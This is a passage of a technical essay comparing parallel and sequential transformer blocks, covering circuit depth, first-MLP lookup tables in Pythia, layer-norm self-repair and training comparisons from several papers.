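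A parallel model is half as deep as a sequential one with the same number of blocks only for chains that alternate between attention heads and MLPs. A chain of six heads needs six blocks in either design. Adding one MLP at the end brings the total to seven blocks in a parallel model but leaves it at six in a sequential one.

Most computations have several chains that branch and join, and the chain that needs the most blocks sets the total. Suppose one chain has three attention sublayers and another goes attention, MLP, attention, MLP. In a sequential model, the first chain needs three blocks and the second needs two, so the total is three. In a parallel model, the first chain still needs three but the second needs four, so the total is four. The parallel model therefore needs a third more blocks for the whole computation, although it needs twice as many for the alternating chain.

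Needing an extra block also matters little if the model has blocks to spare. A two-step chain that takes two blocks instead of one fits easily into a 24-block model, provided that the rest of the computation can use the result a block later. The parallel design makes a circuit impossible only when its longest chain needs more blocks than the model has.

### Exchanging depth for width

A parallel model with 2L blocks can compute anything that a sequential model with L blocks can. Two parallel blocks replace each sequential block. The first contains the sequential block's attention sublayer and an MLP whose output is zero. The second contains the sequential block's MLP and an attention sublayer whose output is zero. Together they compute exactly what the sequential block does, layer norms included. This is a wasteful way to build a model, because half the sublayers do nothing.

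A sequential model can reproduce a parallel one with the same number of blocks if its residual stream is twice as wide. If we ignore layer norm, the stream can be divided into a main half, which holds the block's input x, and an empty spare half. Attention reads the main half and writes its output to the spare half. The MLP then computes its usual function of the main half, which doesn't yet contain attention's output. It also adds the contents of the spare half to the main half and clears the spare half for the next block. The main half now contains x + Attn(x) + MLP(x), as in a parallel block.

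Moving a number through an MLP's nonlinear function takes two extra hidden units, because

GeLU(z) − GeLU(−z) = z

and the same identity holds for ReLU.

If we ignore layer norm and allow for the extra width, proofs that a task needs a certain number of sequential blocks also apply to parallel blocks. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) describes a proof by Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky that a transformer with one layer and one head cannot perform the induction task unless it is exponentially wider than a two-layer transformer that can. The same limit holds for a single parallel block, since a sequential block of twice the width could compute whatever it computes.

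Results in the opposite direction do not carry over as easily. A proof that two sequential blocks are enough for a task may rely on the step from attention to MLP within a block. In that case, the proof by itself shows only that four parallel blocks are enough.

### Modular addition

The effect of a missing step is easiest to see in a model with one block. Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small sequential transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means finding the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. The input is three tokens, a, b and "=", and the model gives its answer at "=".

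The model represents each number by sines and cosines at a few frequencies. Attention copies this information from a and b to the "=" position, and the MLP combines it. For a frequency w, the combination follows the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb).

The final layer uses the result to give each candidate answer c a score that contains cos(w(a + b − c)). This cosine is highest when c is correct, and adding the cosines for several frequencies w makes the correct answer stand out.

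In a parallel block, the MLP at "=" would read the stream before attention had copied anything there. Its only input would be the embedding of "=" and its position, which are the same for every sum, so its output would be constant. The MLPs at the other two positions could process a or b, but the single attention sublayer would already have run, so their results could not reach "=".

This leaves attention to combine the numbers. The query at "=" is also constant, so a head's score for the first number depends only on a, and its score for the second depends only on b. Call them s(a) and t(b). If v(a) and u(b) are what the head would write when attending to one of the numbers alone, its output is

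[e^s(a) v(a) + e^t(b) u(b) + k₀] / [e^s(a) + e^t(b) + k₁]

where k₀ and k₁ come from the "=" token and are constant. The numerator is a function of a plus a function of b plus a constant. The only place where a and b interact is the denominator, which is the softmax normalisation that makes the attention weights add up to one.

The task would be impossible without that interaction. If the denominator were constant, the logit of each answer c would have the form f_c(a) + g_c(b). When a is fixed and b takes all 113 values, the correct answer takes each value of c exactly once, and the same is true when b is fixed and a varies. Averaged over all pairs (a, b), the correct answer's logit therefore equals the mean logit of all 113 answers.

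The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer. With logits of this form, an additive model's average loss over all pairs can't be lower than log 113, or about 4.73, however many heads it has. A model that gives every answer the same probability has this same loss. The bound holds because the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of 113 logits is always at least their mean plus log 113.

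In a one-block parallel model, a and b can therefore interact only through the softmax denominator, at least if the model has no layer norm, like the network Nanda and colleagues studied. For example, if s(a) is very large for certain values of a, the head ignores b for those values and attends to it for others. The formula doesn't show whether a few heads could solve the whole task this way, or whether training would find the weights.

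A second parallel block removes the difficulty. Attention in block 1 copies both numbers to "=", and the MLP in block 2 combines them. This matches the depth rule, under which a chain of attention followed by an MLP needs one sequential block or two parallel ones.

### Induction on Markov chains

In a Markov chain of order k, the probability of the next symbol depends only on the last k symbols. To predict such a sequence from context, a model can find earlier occurrences of the same k symbols in the same order and count what came next. This is ordinary induction when k = 1, but for larger k the model has to match several symbols at once.

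*What One Cannot, Two Can* shows how to do this with two attention sublayers of one head each. At every position n, the first head makes a weighted average of the k preceding symbols. The weights grow by a factor of three with each step back, so that the average preserves their order. For k = 2, with e(x) as the vector for symbol x, it is

vₙ = ¼ e(xₙ₋₁) + ¾ e(xₙ₋₂).

This describes what came before position n. To find a match, the last position also needs a description of its own recent symbols that includes the current one:

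uₙ = ¼ e(xₙ) + ¾ e(xₙ₋₁).

The second head compares u at the last position with v at each earlier position. When the two are equal, the symbol at that earlier position followed the same pair that now ends the sequence, and the head copies that symbol.

The MLP's main job is to make u out of v. It finds the oldest symbol in v, which it can do because that symbol's weight is larger than all the other weights put together. It then removes this symbol, triples the remaining weights and adds the current symbol. For k = 2:

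uₙ = 3vₙ − (9/4) e(xₙ₋₂) + ¼ e(xₙ).

Finding the oldest symbol requires a threshold, which is nonlinear. In the sequential version, the MLP comes directly after the first head and can be in the same block.

The number of parallel blocks this construction needs depends on what counts as one MLP. If everything between the two heads is a single MLP sublayer, the chain is attention → MLP → attention, which needs three parallel blocks or two sequential ones. The full proof puts three MLP layers between the heads, each with its own residual connection. One finds the oldest symbol, one computes u and scales it to unit length, and one scales v to unit length. With one MLP layer per block, the construction needs five parallel blocks or four sequential ones. A variant that normalises the queries and keys in the second attention sublayer needs one fewer MLP layer, so it needs four parallel blocks or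 three sequential ones.

None of these figures is a lower bound for the task. The same paper gives another construction, in which one head in the first attention sublayer makes v and a second makes u, so no MLP has to turn one into the other. If the second attention sublayer normalises its queries and keys, this construction needs no MLP between the two attention sublayers, and two parallel blocks are enough. Its stream is no wider than in the one-head construction.

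| Construction | Sequential blocks | Parallel blocks |
|---|---|---|
| One head, all MLP layers counted as one sublayer | 2 | 3 |
| One head, three separate MLP layers | 4 | 5 |
| One head, two MLP layers, normalised queries and keys | 3 | 4 |
| Two heads at first, normalised queries and keys | 2 | 2 |

For this task, one extra head can completely replace the within-block step, so a parallel model that learned to predict high-order chains might use a different circuit from a sequential model without needing to be deeper.

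*What One Cannot, Two Can* also reports the attention patterns of a trained two-layer sequential model with one head per layer, on chains of order 3. In the first layer, attention increased over the three preceding positions and then dropped to zero, as in the one-head construction. The second layer's attention was close to the ideal matching pattern. This suggests that the trained model learned something similar to the construction, although attention patterns alone can't show that the MLP computes u as the proof describes.

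### What a trained two-block model uses

Gibson and colleagues traced the edges in trained models more directly. They trained sequential transformers with two blocks on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains with ten states each. When the set was small, a model could memorise the chains and use the context to identify which one had produced the sequence, but when the set was large, it did better to estimate the transition probabilities from the context. Each approach had a simple version based on how often single states occurred, and a better one based on pairs of consecutive states.

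To find the circuit behind each strategy, Gibson and colleagues replaced the vector carried by one edge at a time with its average over a batch of 512 sequences and measured how much the predictions changed. They kept the edges with large effects, then tested the resulting circuits by removing everything else and adding or deleting single edges. The number of blocks for each chain follows from the depth rule:

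| Strategy | Longest chain in the circuit | Sequential blocks | Parallel blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate from single states | Attention → MLP | 1 | 2 |
| Memorise, using single states | Attention → MLP → MLP | 2 | 3 |
| Estimate from pairs | Attention → MLP → attention → MLP | 2 | 4 |
| Memorise, using pairs | Attention → MLP → attention → MLP | 2 | 4 |

All four circuits use the step from attention to the MLP in the first block. Only the simplest circuit would fit unchanged into two parallel blocks.

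The step is easiest to explain for memorising with pairs. The first attention sublayer brings the previous state to each position, and the first MLP turns the previous and current states into a code for the pair. The second attention sublayer averages these codes over the whole sequence, and the second MLP uses the average and the current state to predict the next state. When Gibson and colleagues transferred this average from one chain's sequence to another's, the model predicted according to the first chain's transition probabilities.

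The pair code has to be nonlinear, for much the same reason as in modular addition. If it were the sum of a function of the previous state and a function of the current state, averaging it would preserve only the frequencies of single states. The sequences ABABABAB and AAAABBBB would then be nearly indistinguishable, because A and B are equally common in both.

In a parallel model, an MLP could first make such a code from the copied state in block 2. The averaging would then happen in block 3 and the prediction in block 4. But a shorter circuit might also work. The second attention sublayer could add a score for the previous state to a score for the current one, and the exponential in the softmax would turn that sum into a product. Some pairs would then get more weight than others without an MLP combining them first.

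The memorising circuit in the table comes from a model trained on 32 chains. In models trained on 64 or 128 chains, the circuits found by tracing needed many more edges to match the full model's performance, though the transfer experiment still worked.

The shorter circuit already known for estimating from pairs is the ordinary induction head, which needs only the two attention sublayers. In the trained model, however, its queries, keys and values came mainly through the first MLP. Gibson and colleagues say that passing through the MLP is unnecessary. Their simplified model without MLPs, which had eight parameters besides its positional biases, learned the same strategy with the same sudden drop in loss. They also observed the drop in a two-layer transformer with the first MLP removed.

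A sequential model can therefore come to rely on the within-block step even where another route would work. Two parallel blocks are enough for an induction head, but not for an MLP that reads its output. In the sequential model, the second MLP can convert the estimated probabilities into the logarithms that the logits require. A parallel model would need a third block to do this in the same way.

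## The first and last blocks of a parallel model

The lack of a step from attention to MLP within each block has its clearest effects in the first and last blocks. The first MLP has no attention output to read, because no block comes before it. The heads in the last block have no MLP after them. Researchers can therefore describe some things exactly in Pythia that they can only approximate in GPT-2.

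### The first MLP as a lookup table

What the first MLP reads depends partly on how the model encodes the order of tokens. GPT-2 adds its position vectors to the token embeddings, so the stream contains position from the start. The rotary encoding in GPT-J and Pythia changes only queries and keys, which it turns by an angle that grows with position. *KVBoost* (2026), a paper on reusing stored keys and values, gives the formula. For a query q at position s and a key k at position t, with R as the rotation for one position, the match is

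(Rˢq)ᵀ(Rᵗk) = qᵀRᵗ⁻ˢk

which depends on the distance between the two tokens but not on where they are in the text. Position therefore affects where a head attends, but the model never adds a position vector to the stream.

The stream entering Pythia's first block contains only the token's embedding, and in a parallel block the MLP reads exactly that. With e(v) as the embedding of token v, its output is

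m(v) = MLP₁(LN(e(v)))

This output is the same wherever v occurs and whatever text surrounds it. Running the MLP once on every token in the vocabulary gives a table with one row per token, and looking up a token's row gives the same result as running the MLP on that token.

The table needs both rotary positions and parallel blocks:

| Position encoding | First MLP reads, sequential | First MLP reads, parallel |
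|---|---|---|
| Learned vectors added to the stream | Token, position and first-block attention (GPT-2) | Token and position |
| Rotary | Token and first-block attention (Llama) | Token only (GPT-J, Pythia) |

In a parallel model with GPT-2's position vectors, the table for the first MLP would need a row for every pair of token and position, or about 51 million rows for some 50,000 tokens and 1,024 positions. *CodeFuse-13B* (2023) describes a model for writing code that uses rotary positions and parallel blocks, both adopted from GPT-J. The model rotates only half of each query and key vector, but its first MLP is still a table with one row per token.

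The table is usually larger than the MLP it replaces. An MLP whose hidden layer is four times as wide as the stream has about 8d² weights, where d is the width of the stream, and the table has 50,000 × d entries. In Pythia-160M, where d is 768, the MLP has 4.7 million weights and the table has 38 million entries. The two are the same size at a width of 6,250, which is close to GPT-NeoX-20B's width of 6,144.

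*MemoryLLM* (2026) applies the same idea to a whole network. Every MLP reads only the token's embedding, so each can be stored as a lookup table and fetched when needed. Removing one of the first few MLPs did much more damage than removing a later one, whereas in a conventional model the damage was greatest near both ends. MLPs that read only the current token seem to be most useful early in the network, and the parallel design has one in its first block.

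In a parallel model with rotary positions, the stream leaving the first block is

e(v) + m(v) + Σₕ h(x)

where the sum is the output of the first block's heads. Those heads read e(v), while every later component reads a stream that contains e(v) + m(v). The first MLP therefore gives each token a second embedding for use after the first block. It does no processing of context, so only 11 of the 12 MLPs in Pythia-160M can use anything that attention has found.

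### Using the first MLP's output as an embedding

Researchers can often work out what a head does from its weights, without running the model on any text. Elhage and colleagues do this with the matrix

W_U W_OV W_E

where W_OV is the product of the head's output and value matrices. Each column shows how the head would change every logit if it attended to one particular token. The calculation assumes that the head reads bare embeddings, whereas a head in the middle of a model reads a stream to which many components have added. A common remedy is to replace the embedding with the first MLP's output:

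W_U W_OV MLP₁(W_E)

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) calls MLP₁(W_E) the "effective embedding" and uses it to study a head in the eleventh block of GPT-2 Small that lowers the logits of words the model is about to repeat. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier components predict "love" again, and the head attends to the first "love" and reduces its logit. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, applying the head's weights to a token's effective embedding puts that token's own logit among the ten lowered most.

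They justified the substitution with an experiment on 3,000 documents. When they subtracted the original token embedding from the stream just after the first MLP, the average loss fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. The later blocks of GPT-2 Small evidently work without the original embedding. One possible reason is that GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so a token's embedding left in the stream tends to predict the same token again, which is rarely right. Pythia has separate matrices, so the result may not apply there.

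Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, used effective embeddings to find heads that raise the score of the next item in a sequence, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday". They found these heads in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. In Pythia-1.4B, they also found that numbers with the same last digit shared a direction in the first MLP's outputs, and that several hidden units were most active at every tenth number. The shared directions also worked for some other sequences. For example, subtracting the direction for 5 from the vector for "fifth" and adding the one for 7 made the successor head favour "eighth".

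Researchers compute MLP₁(W_E) by running the first MLP without any attention output. In a parallel model, leaving it out does not change the MLP's output, because the first MLP never reads the first block's attention output. The vectors that Gould and colleagues edited in Pythia-1.4B are therefore the ones the first MLP writes every time those tokens occur. In a sequential model, the first MLP reads e(v) + a, where a is the first block's attention output, so its output differs from MLP₁(W_E) by the within-block term δ, which varies from one text to another. In GPT-2, the position vector adds further variation.

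The exactness covers only the first MLP's output. A head halfway through Pythia also reads the original embedding, the attention outputs and everything later MLPs have added. In Pythia, the vector that includes everything the token itself contributes by the end of the first block is e(v) + m(v), not m(v) alone.

McDougall and colleagues measured how much their approximation left out in GPT-2 Small. They took the tokens the head attended to most and kept only the part of the head's key input that pointed along the effective embedding. Attention to these tokens had averaged 0.21, and it fell by a median of 0.09. They then used a different vector in place of the effective embedding, taken from a run in which every head could attend only to the current token and a marker at the start of the text. That vector included what the first ten blocks compute from the token without context, and the median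 fall shrank to 0.06. Some of the original error therefore came from blocks after the first, and a parallel model would have that error too.

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, applied the method on a larger scale, to every head in six models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Phi-2 and Llama-3.1 families. For 20 relations, such as country to capital, they checked how often a head's weights mapped the first word to the second. They usually put token embeddings through the first layer norm and MLP before applying a head's weights. For heads in the first block they used the bare embeddings, since these heads run before the first MLP. The bare embedding is also the right input in Pythia, where these heads run alongside the MLP. In Llama-3.1 70B they skipped the MLP for all heads because this gave better results. They don't explain why it did,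 and they kept the MLP step for the smaller Llama model.

Elhelo and Geva tested the scores by running the models on prompts such as "This is a document about England" and checking which words each head promoted. When a head could attend only to the last token, its score from the weights usually matched its behaviour well. In Pythia 12B, the correlation was 0.89 for copying words and 0.93 for mapping countries to capitals. With normal attention, the correlation for copying fell to 0.60 in Pythia 12B, but only from 0.76 to 0.73 in Llama-3.1 8B. They also saw some larger drops in both Pythia and GPT-2 xl. An exact value for the first MLP evidently doesn't guarantee the whole method will work better, because what a head does also depends on where it attends.

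### Words split over several tokens

Effective embeddings describe single tokens, but many words are split into more than one. GPT-2's tokeniser, for example, splits "Berkeley" into "Ber" and "keley" when no space comes before it. To treat the two pieces as one word, the model needs a component at "keley" that responds to the pair.

In a sequential model, a head in block 1 can copy "Ber" to the position of "keley", and the MLP in block 1 can respond to the combination. In Pythia, the MLP in block 1 gives the same output for "keley" whatever token comes before it. The first MLP that can respond to the combination is in block 2.

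Until then, the stream at "keley" contains only the sum of separate contributions from the two pieces. A head in block 2 that copies this sum will process "Ber" and "keley" much as it would process each of them in any other pair, apart from the shared effect of layer norm. The first block's heads can partly overcome this, because their attention weights depend on both tokens and the distance between them. A head could attend strongly to the preceding token only when the two pieces belong together. But Pythia-160M has 12 heads in a block, compared with 3,072 hidden units in an MLP, so few heads are available to recognise thousands of words.

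A one-block delay seems to do little harm in larger models. Pythia 6.9B, for example, has 32 blocks, so the delay still leaves 31. Elhelo and Geva repeated their test with names that span several tokens in GPT-2 xl, Pythia 6.9B and Pythia 12B. In 53 of 64 combinations of model and relation, the correlation was at most 0.05 lower than for single tokens, and in some it was higher. In the other 11 it fell by no more than 0.13. This suggests that many heads receive a usable representation of the whole name in both sequential and parallel models, though the test doesn't show which block produced it.

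### Heads with nothing after them

After the last block, the model applies a final layer norm and the unembedding to get the logits. Heads in the last block have no later heads to influence in either design. Their output still feeds into the final MLP in a sequential model, but in a parallel model it goes only to the final norm and the unembedding.

This makes the last block of a parallel model a good place to study self-repair. Researchers often judge a head's importance by ablating it, which means removing or replacing its output, and measuring how far the correct token's logit falls. The fall is often smaller than expected from the head's direct effect, which is what its output adds to the logit without passing through later heads or MLPs. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference:

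self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

Earlier explanations relied on later components changing their output. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the output of one attention layer at a time in a language model with 7 billion parameters. In one example, they ablated attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then contributed more to the predicted token. Some late MLPs had been lowering that token's logit and lowered it less after the ablation. (The paper's formula for its MLPs has them reading the stream as it entered the block, which would make the model parallel. The text calls the architecture standard, so the formula may be a simplification.)

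McGrath and colleagues used a fixed normalisation factor to measure each layer's direct effect, which makes the contributions easy to add up but hides any effect of a change in that factor. Rushing and Nanda expected nearly all self-repair to come from heads and MLPs. But when they ablated heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training data, they found self-repair even for heads in the last block. Because Pythia-1B is a parallel model, no head or MLP could have compensated for those heads, which leaves only the final layer norm.

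### How layer norm compensates for a missing head

Layer norm divides the stream by its standard deviation, S. If an ablation makes S smaller, the remaining logits grow.

Rushing and Nanda derived the size of this effect for a head in the last block of a parallel model. Let r be the final stream after subtracting its mean, and u the unembedding vector of the correct token, with the norm's learned scale folded in. Leaving out biases, the logit is r·u / S. Ablating the head changes its output by Δh and the standard deviation from S to S′, so

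new logit = (r + Δh)·u / S′ = (S/S′)(logit + ΔDE)

where ΔDE = Δh·u / S. Subtracting the original logit gives their formula:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) logit + (S/S′) ΔDE

The first term is the rescaling of the existing logit, and the second is the expected loss, slightly magnified. Subtracting ΔDE leaves the self-repair:

(S/S′ − 1)(logit + ΔDE)

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 12 and the head supplies 1 of it. If ablating the head makes S/S′ 1.02, the remaining 11 becomes 11.22. The logit falls by 0.78 instead of 1, so the self-repair is 0.22. A small change in scale matters because it multiplies the whole remaining logit, which is usually much larger than one head's contribution. If the head supplies only 0.5 and the ratio is 1.05, the logit rises from 12 to 12.075. Removing a head that supports the correct answer can therefore raise that answer's logit. Rushing and Nanda observed such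 increases when they replaced the output of a last-block head in Pythia-160M with zeros.

The norm multiplies all logits by the same factor, which does not restore the head's particular function. The top token's lead therefore grows whether or not that token is correct. If S/S′ is 1.02, a lead of 10 grows by 0.2.

Whether S falls depends on how the head's output relates to the rest of the stream. Write c for everything in the final stream except the head's output h, again with means subtracted. Replacing h with h′ reduces the squared length of the stream by

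2c·h + |h|² − 2c·h′ − |h′|²

S is proportional to this length. If h′ is zero, the stream gets shorter unless h points strongly against c. If h′ comes from unrelated text, it adds back some length but probably doesn't line up with c as h did. Rushing and Nanda suggest that this alignment is common because components often support the same prediction.

They tested the explanation on a head called L11H2 in Pythia-160M. The name counts from zero, so it is the third head in the twelfth and last block. They ablated it in three ways on a million tokens and kept the 2% of tokens for which its direct effect was largest:

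| Ablation | What replaces the head's output | Tokens with S/S′ above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Resample | Its output on other text | 90.66% |
| Mean | Its average output over a batch | 98.75% |
| Zero | A vector of zeros | 100% |

Rushing and Nanda picked L11H2 because it showed the effect well, and on the selected tokens the head strongly favours the correct answer, so these percentages don't describe a typical head or token. Other components probably favour the correct answer on those tokens too, which makes alignment with the rest of the stream more likely. The percentages also measure how often the ratio exceeded 1, not by how much. Even so, the experiment shows that layer norm alone can cause self-repair, which would be much harder to establish with an MLP in between.

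### How much self-repair comes from layer norm

For heads in earlier blocks, layer norm is only one of several possible causes of self-repair. To separate them, Rushing and Nanda added up the changes in the direct effects of all later heads and MLPs, and attributed the rest of the self-repair to the final norm. Heads in the last block of a parallel model have no later heads or MLPs, so the final norm accounts for all of their self-repair.

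Across many layers of several models, layer norm made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda averaged over only the 2% of tokens with the largest direct effect for each head, and limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100. They did this because a few tokens with tiny direct effects otherwise produced extreme percentages that swamped the average. They warn that, because of the limits, the figure could partly mean that the norm's effect is larger than the head's own on 30% of tokens. They recommend treating it as a sign that the mechanism matters rather than as a precise measurement.

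Rushing and Nanda also describe the 30% in places as a share of the self-repair, but their calculation supports reading it as a share of the head's direct effect. For example, if a head's direct effect is 1 and the total self-repair is 0.6, a contribution of 0.3 from layer norm is 30% of the direct effect but half of the self-repair.

### The same position in GPT-2

A head in the last block of GPT-2 still has an MLP after it. Ablating the head changes what this MLP reads, so the formula needs another term:

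Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) logit + (S/S′)(ΔDE_head + ΔDE_MLP)

The MLP's response can also change S′, since its output is part of the final stream. A researcher could remove both effects by holding the MLP's output fixed, but Pythia's architecture already does this.

The additional term could be large. An MLP can partly cancel an earlier component's contribution, which Rushing and Nanda call erasure. If a head adds 1 to a logit and the MLP responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3 before any rescaling. They found this kind of response in the final MLP of Pythia-160M when they ablated a head in the block before it. On many tokens, the hidden unit that compensated most had been lowering the correct token's logit and lowered it less after the ablation. Different units did this on different tokens, and even the most frequent was among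 the top ten on only 16% of them. GPT-2's final MLP could respond in the same way to heads in the last block, whereas Pythia's can respond only to heads in earlier blocks.

Self-repair by other heads is possible in both designs, as long as the ablated head isn't in the last block. In GPT-2 Small, McDougall and colleagues ablated three heads that copy a name to the output. Two heads in the eleventh and twelfth blocks normally lower that name's score, and after the ablation they lowered it less. They accounted for 39% of the self-repair by later heads. The connections involved all run from one block to a later one, so a parallel model could have them too.

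The norm's effect also appears in GPT-2. Rushing and Nanda measured S/S′ for two last-block heads of GPT-2 Small. For one head, replacing the output with zeros changed the scale much more than the other two ablations. For the other head, all three had similar effects. The choice of ablation can therefore affect a head's apparent importance in both parallel and sequential models. They suggest avoiding zero ablation or keeping the norm's scale fixed. With the scale fixed, ablating a last-block head in Pythia changes the logit by exactly ΔDE. In GPT-2, the final MLP can still make the logit change differ from ΔDE.

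## How much trained models use the step from attention to MLP within a block

A parallel model lacks the step from attention to MLP within a block, but it may learn another way to do the same work. Researchers have trained matched models with and without the step and compared their losses. These comparisons measure how much the step helps when a model can adapt to its absence during training. Measuring how much a trained sequential model relies on the step requires cutting it after training. Some experiments also run parts of a trained model in parallel, but most of these cut the connections between blocks and leave the within-block step in place.

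### Models trained both ways

Google's researchers compared the parallel and sequential designs in 2022, while developing PaLM. The parallel version was slightly worse at 8 billion parameters and just as good at 62 billion. From these results they extrapolated that it would also match the sequential version at 540 billion, the size of the largest PaLM model.

Later papers often assume that parallel blocks lose little performance. *Simplifying Transformer Blocks* (He and Hofmann, 2023) describes the parallel block as having "minimal performance loss". Its own simplified block runs attention and the MLP in parallel, and also drops the skip connections and the heads' value and output matrices. The paper reports that this block learns as much per training step as the standard sequential block. Because the block changes so many things at once, this result doesn't isolate the effect of removing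 the step from attention to MLP.

Two papers come closer, although both include the parallel block only as a baseline for a new design. In *Ladder-Residual*, Zhang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.2 and 3.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. In *First Attentions Last*, Kim, Na and colleagues (2025) trained a GPT-2-style model with 774 million parameters on one pass through a web corpus, by their count about 4 billion tokens. Both papers report perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. The last column gives the difference in loss, calculated as the difference between the logarithms of the two perplexities.

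| Experiment | Parameters | Training tokens | Sequential perplexity | Parallel perplexity | Loss difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 774 million | 4 billion | 17.75 | 17.80 | 0.003 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1.2 billion | 100 billion | 18.54 | 18.95 | 0.022 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3.5 billion | 100 billion | 14.48 | 14.96 | 0.033 |

The parallel model is slightly worse in every comparison. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, going from 1.2 to 3.5 billion parameters lowered the sequential model's loss by 0.247. Using the parallel design instead raised the loss by roughly a tenth of that amount. The parallel model's average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests was also about one percentage point lower at both sizes.

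The gap in these figures is larger at 3.5 billion parameters than at 1.2 billion, whereas for PaLM it closed with size. All three models are smaller than PaLM's 8-billion version, so the results don't contradict Google's, but they don't support the extrapolation either. The amount of training may matter too. The 774-million model was trained on only about five tokens per parameter, compared with 83 for the 1.2-billion model, and a short run could end before a difference between the two designs appears.

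Random variation is another problem. Kim and colleagues say that they could not afford to train several copies of each model, and another of their results suggests that a difference of 0.05 in perplexity means very little. They trained a model that was parallel everywhere except in the first block, where the MLP could read attention's output. Its perplexity was 17.98, worse than the fully parallel model's 17.80, even though it had one more connection.

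The main design in *Ladder-Residual* raises a similar doubt. In a Ladder model, each sublayer reads the stream as it was before the preceding sublayer added its output. The MLP therefore reads the stream without its own block's attention output, as in a parallel block, and attention reads it without the previous block's MLP output. Even with these additional connections missing, the Ladder model's perplexity (18.42 and 14.90) was lower than the parallel model's at both sizes, and at 1.2 billion parameters it was also lower than the sequential model's. Either the differences between single runs are about as large as the effect, or the wiring affects how easily a model trains as well as what it can compute.

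Sonkar and Baraniuk compared the designs in BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, two 24-block models that read text in both directions. To make the parallel versions, they started from the weights of the sequential models and continued training with the new wiring for 72 hours. On six language-understanding tasks, average scores went from 89.6 to 89.5 for BERT and from 92.8 to 92.2 for RoBERTa. They suggest that the larger drop for RoBERTa comes from its much smaller training set, 20 gigabytes of text compared with 160 for the original. The experiment shows that a sequential model can adjust to parallel blocks with fairly little training. It is weaker evidence about what a parallel model would learn from scratch, because the parallel versions started with weights learned by sequential training.

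### Cutting the step in a finished model

Before training their own models, Kim and colleagues took existing sequential models and disconnected attention from the MLP in every block. Attention's output was still added to the stream, so later blocks received it, but the MLP in the same block received x instead of x + a. This is the same as running a sequential model's weights with the parallel formula. For comparison, they also removed the attention sublayers.

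| Model | Test material | Original perplexity | Step cut | Attention removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Wikipedia text | 7.39 | 892.12 | 5,339.99 |
| Code Llama 34B | Code | 1.80 | 37.06 | 1,484.52 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | Image captions | 25.12 | 504.72 | 3,995.84 |

Cutting the step from attention to MLP raises the average loss of Llama 2 7B from 2.0 to 6.8, a perplexity of 892, which makes the model useless in practice. The increase is more than a hundred times the largest difference in loss between models trained with sequential and parallel blocks. As Kim and colleagues emphasise, removing attention does far more harm. Still, sequential models evidently come to depend on this step, even though parallel models work without it.

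The damage may be smaller in larger models. Code Llama 34B is damaged less than Llama 2 7B, but code is also much more predictable than Wikipedia text. Kim and colleagues also tested GPT-2 models with 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters on the same texts, and cutting the step undid less of attention's contribution as model size increased.

Part of the damage could have little to do with circuits. The heads in a block may add roughly the same vector to the stream at every position. That vector would carry no information about the text, but the MLP's weights would have adapted to it, so removing it would disturb every hidden unit. Replacing attention's output with its average over many texts, only in the MLP's input, would remove the information but keep this vector. Errors also accumulate, because each MLP after the first block reads a stream that already contains the wrong outputs of earlier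 MLPs.

Cutting the step in all the blocks at once also doesn't show where it matters most. The first block is a likely place. When Kim and colleagues removed attention from one block of GPT-2 at a time, perplexity rose far more for the first block than for any later one. Cutting the step in Llama 2's first block turns that block's MLP into a lookup table over tokens, like Pythia's, but the rest of Llama 2, unlike the rest of Pythia, wasn't trained with such a table.

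### Replacing the step with the first block's attention

Kim and colleagues concluded that the MLP needs some attention signal but that it need not come from the same block. In their design, First Attentions Last or FAL, every MLP receives the output of the first block's attention, a₁, instead of its own block's:

y = x + Attn(LN(x)) + MLP(LN(x) + LN(a₁))

They chose the first block partly because the loss is most sensitive to its attention output. In Llama 2 7B, the gradient there was 5.9 times the average for later blocks, and in Code Llama 34B it was 7.0 times. Scale may explain some of this, since the residual stream is usually smallest at the start and layer norm then magnifies any change to it.

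At 774 million parameters, FAL reached a perplexity of 17.55, better than both the parallel model at 17.80 and the sequential one at 17.75. With 1.5 billion parameters it reached 14.23, compared with 14.72 for the sequential model. (They didn't train a parallel model of that size.)

It isn't obvious why this helps, because a₁ is already in the stream from the first block onwards, so FAL gives later MLPs no information that a parallel model's MLPs lack. It does change the strength of the signal, since a₁ reaches every MLP at a steady size however much the later blocks have added to the stream. In the first block, a₁ is the block's own attention output, so FAL keeps the step from attention to MLP there and drops it in every other block.

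One of their control experiments shows how much scaling matters. They gave each MLP its own block's attention output, as in a sequential model, but normalised it separately, so that the MLP read LN(x) + LN(a). This keeps every connection, but a weak attention output reaches the MLP at the same strength as a strong one. Perplexity rose to 21.34, a far larger increase than the 0.05 from leaving the attention output out of the MLP's input.

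A variant called FAL+ keeps the within-block step and also adds a₁. Comparing FAL+ with FAL gives another estimate of the step's effect, in models whose MLPs all receive the first attention output directly. FAL+ had a lower loss than FAL, by 0.018 at 774 million parameters and 0.008 at 1.5 billion. These are again single runs, and the larger FAL model scored higher than the larger FAL+ model on a set of language-understanding tests, 56.9 compared with 55.4.

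### Cutting connections between blocks

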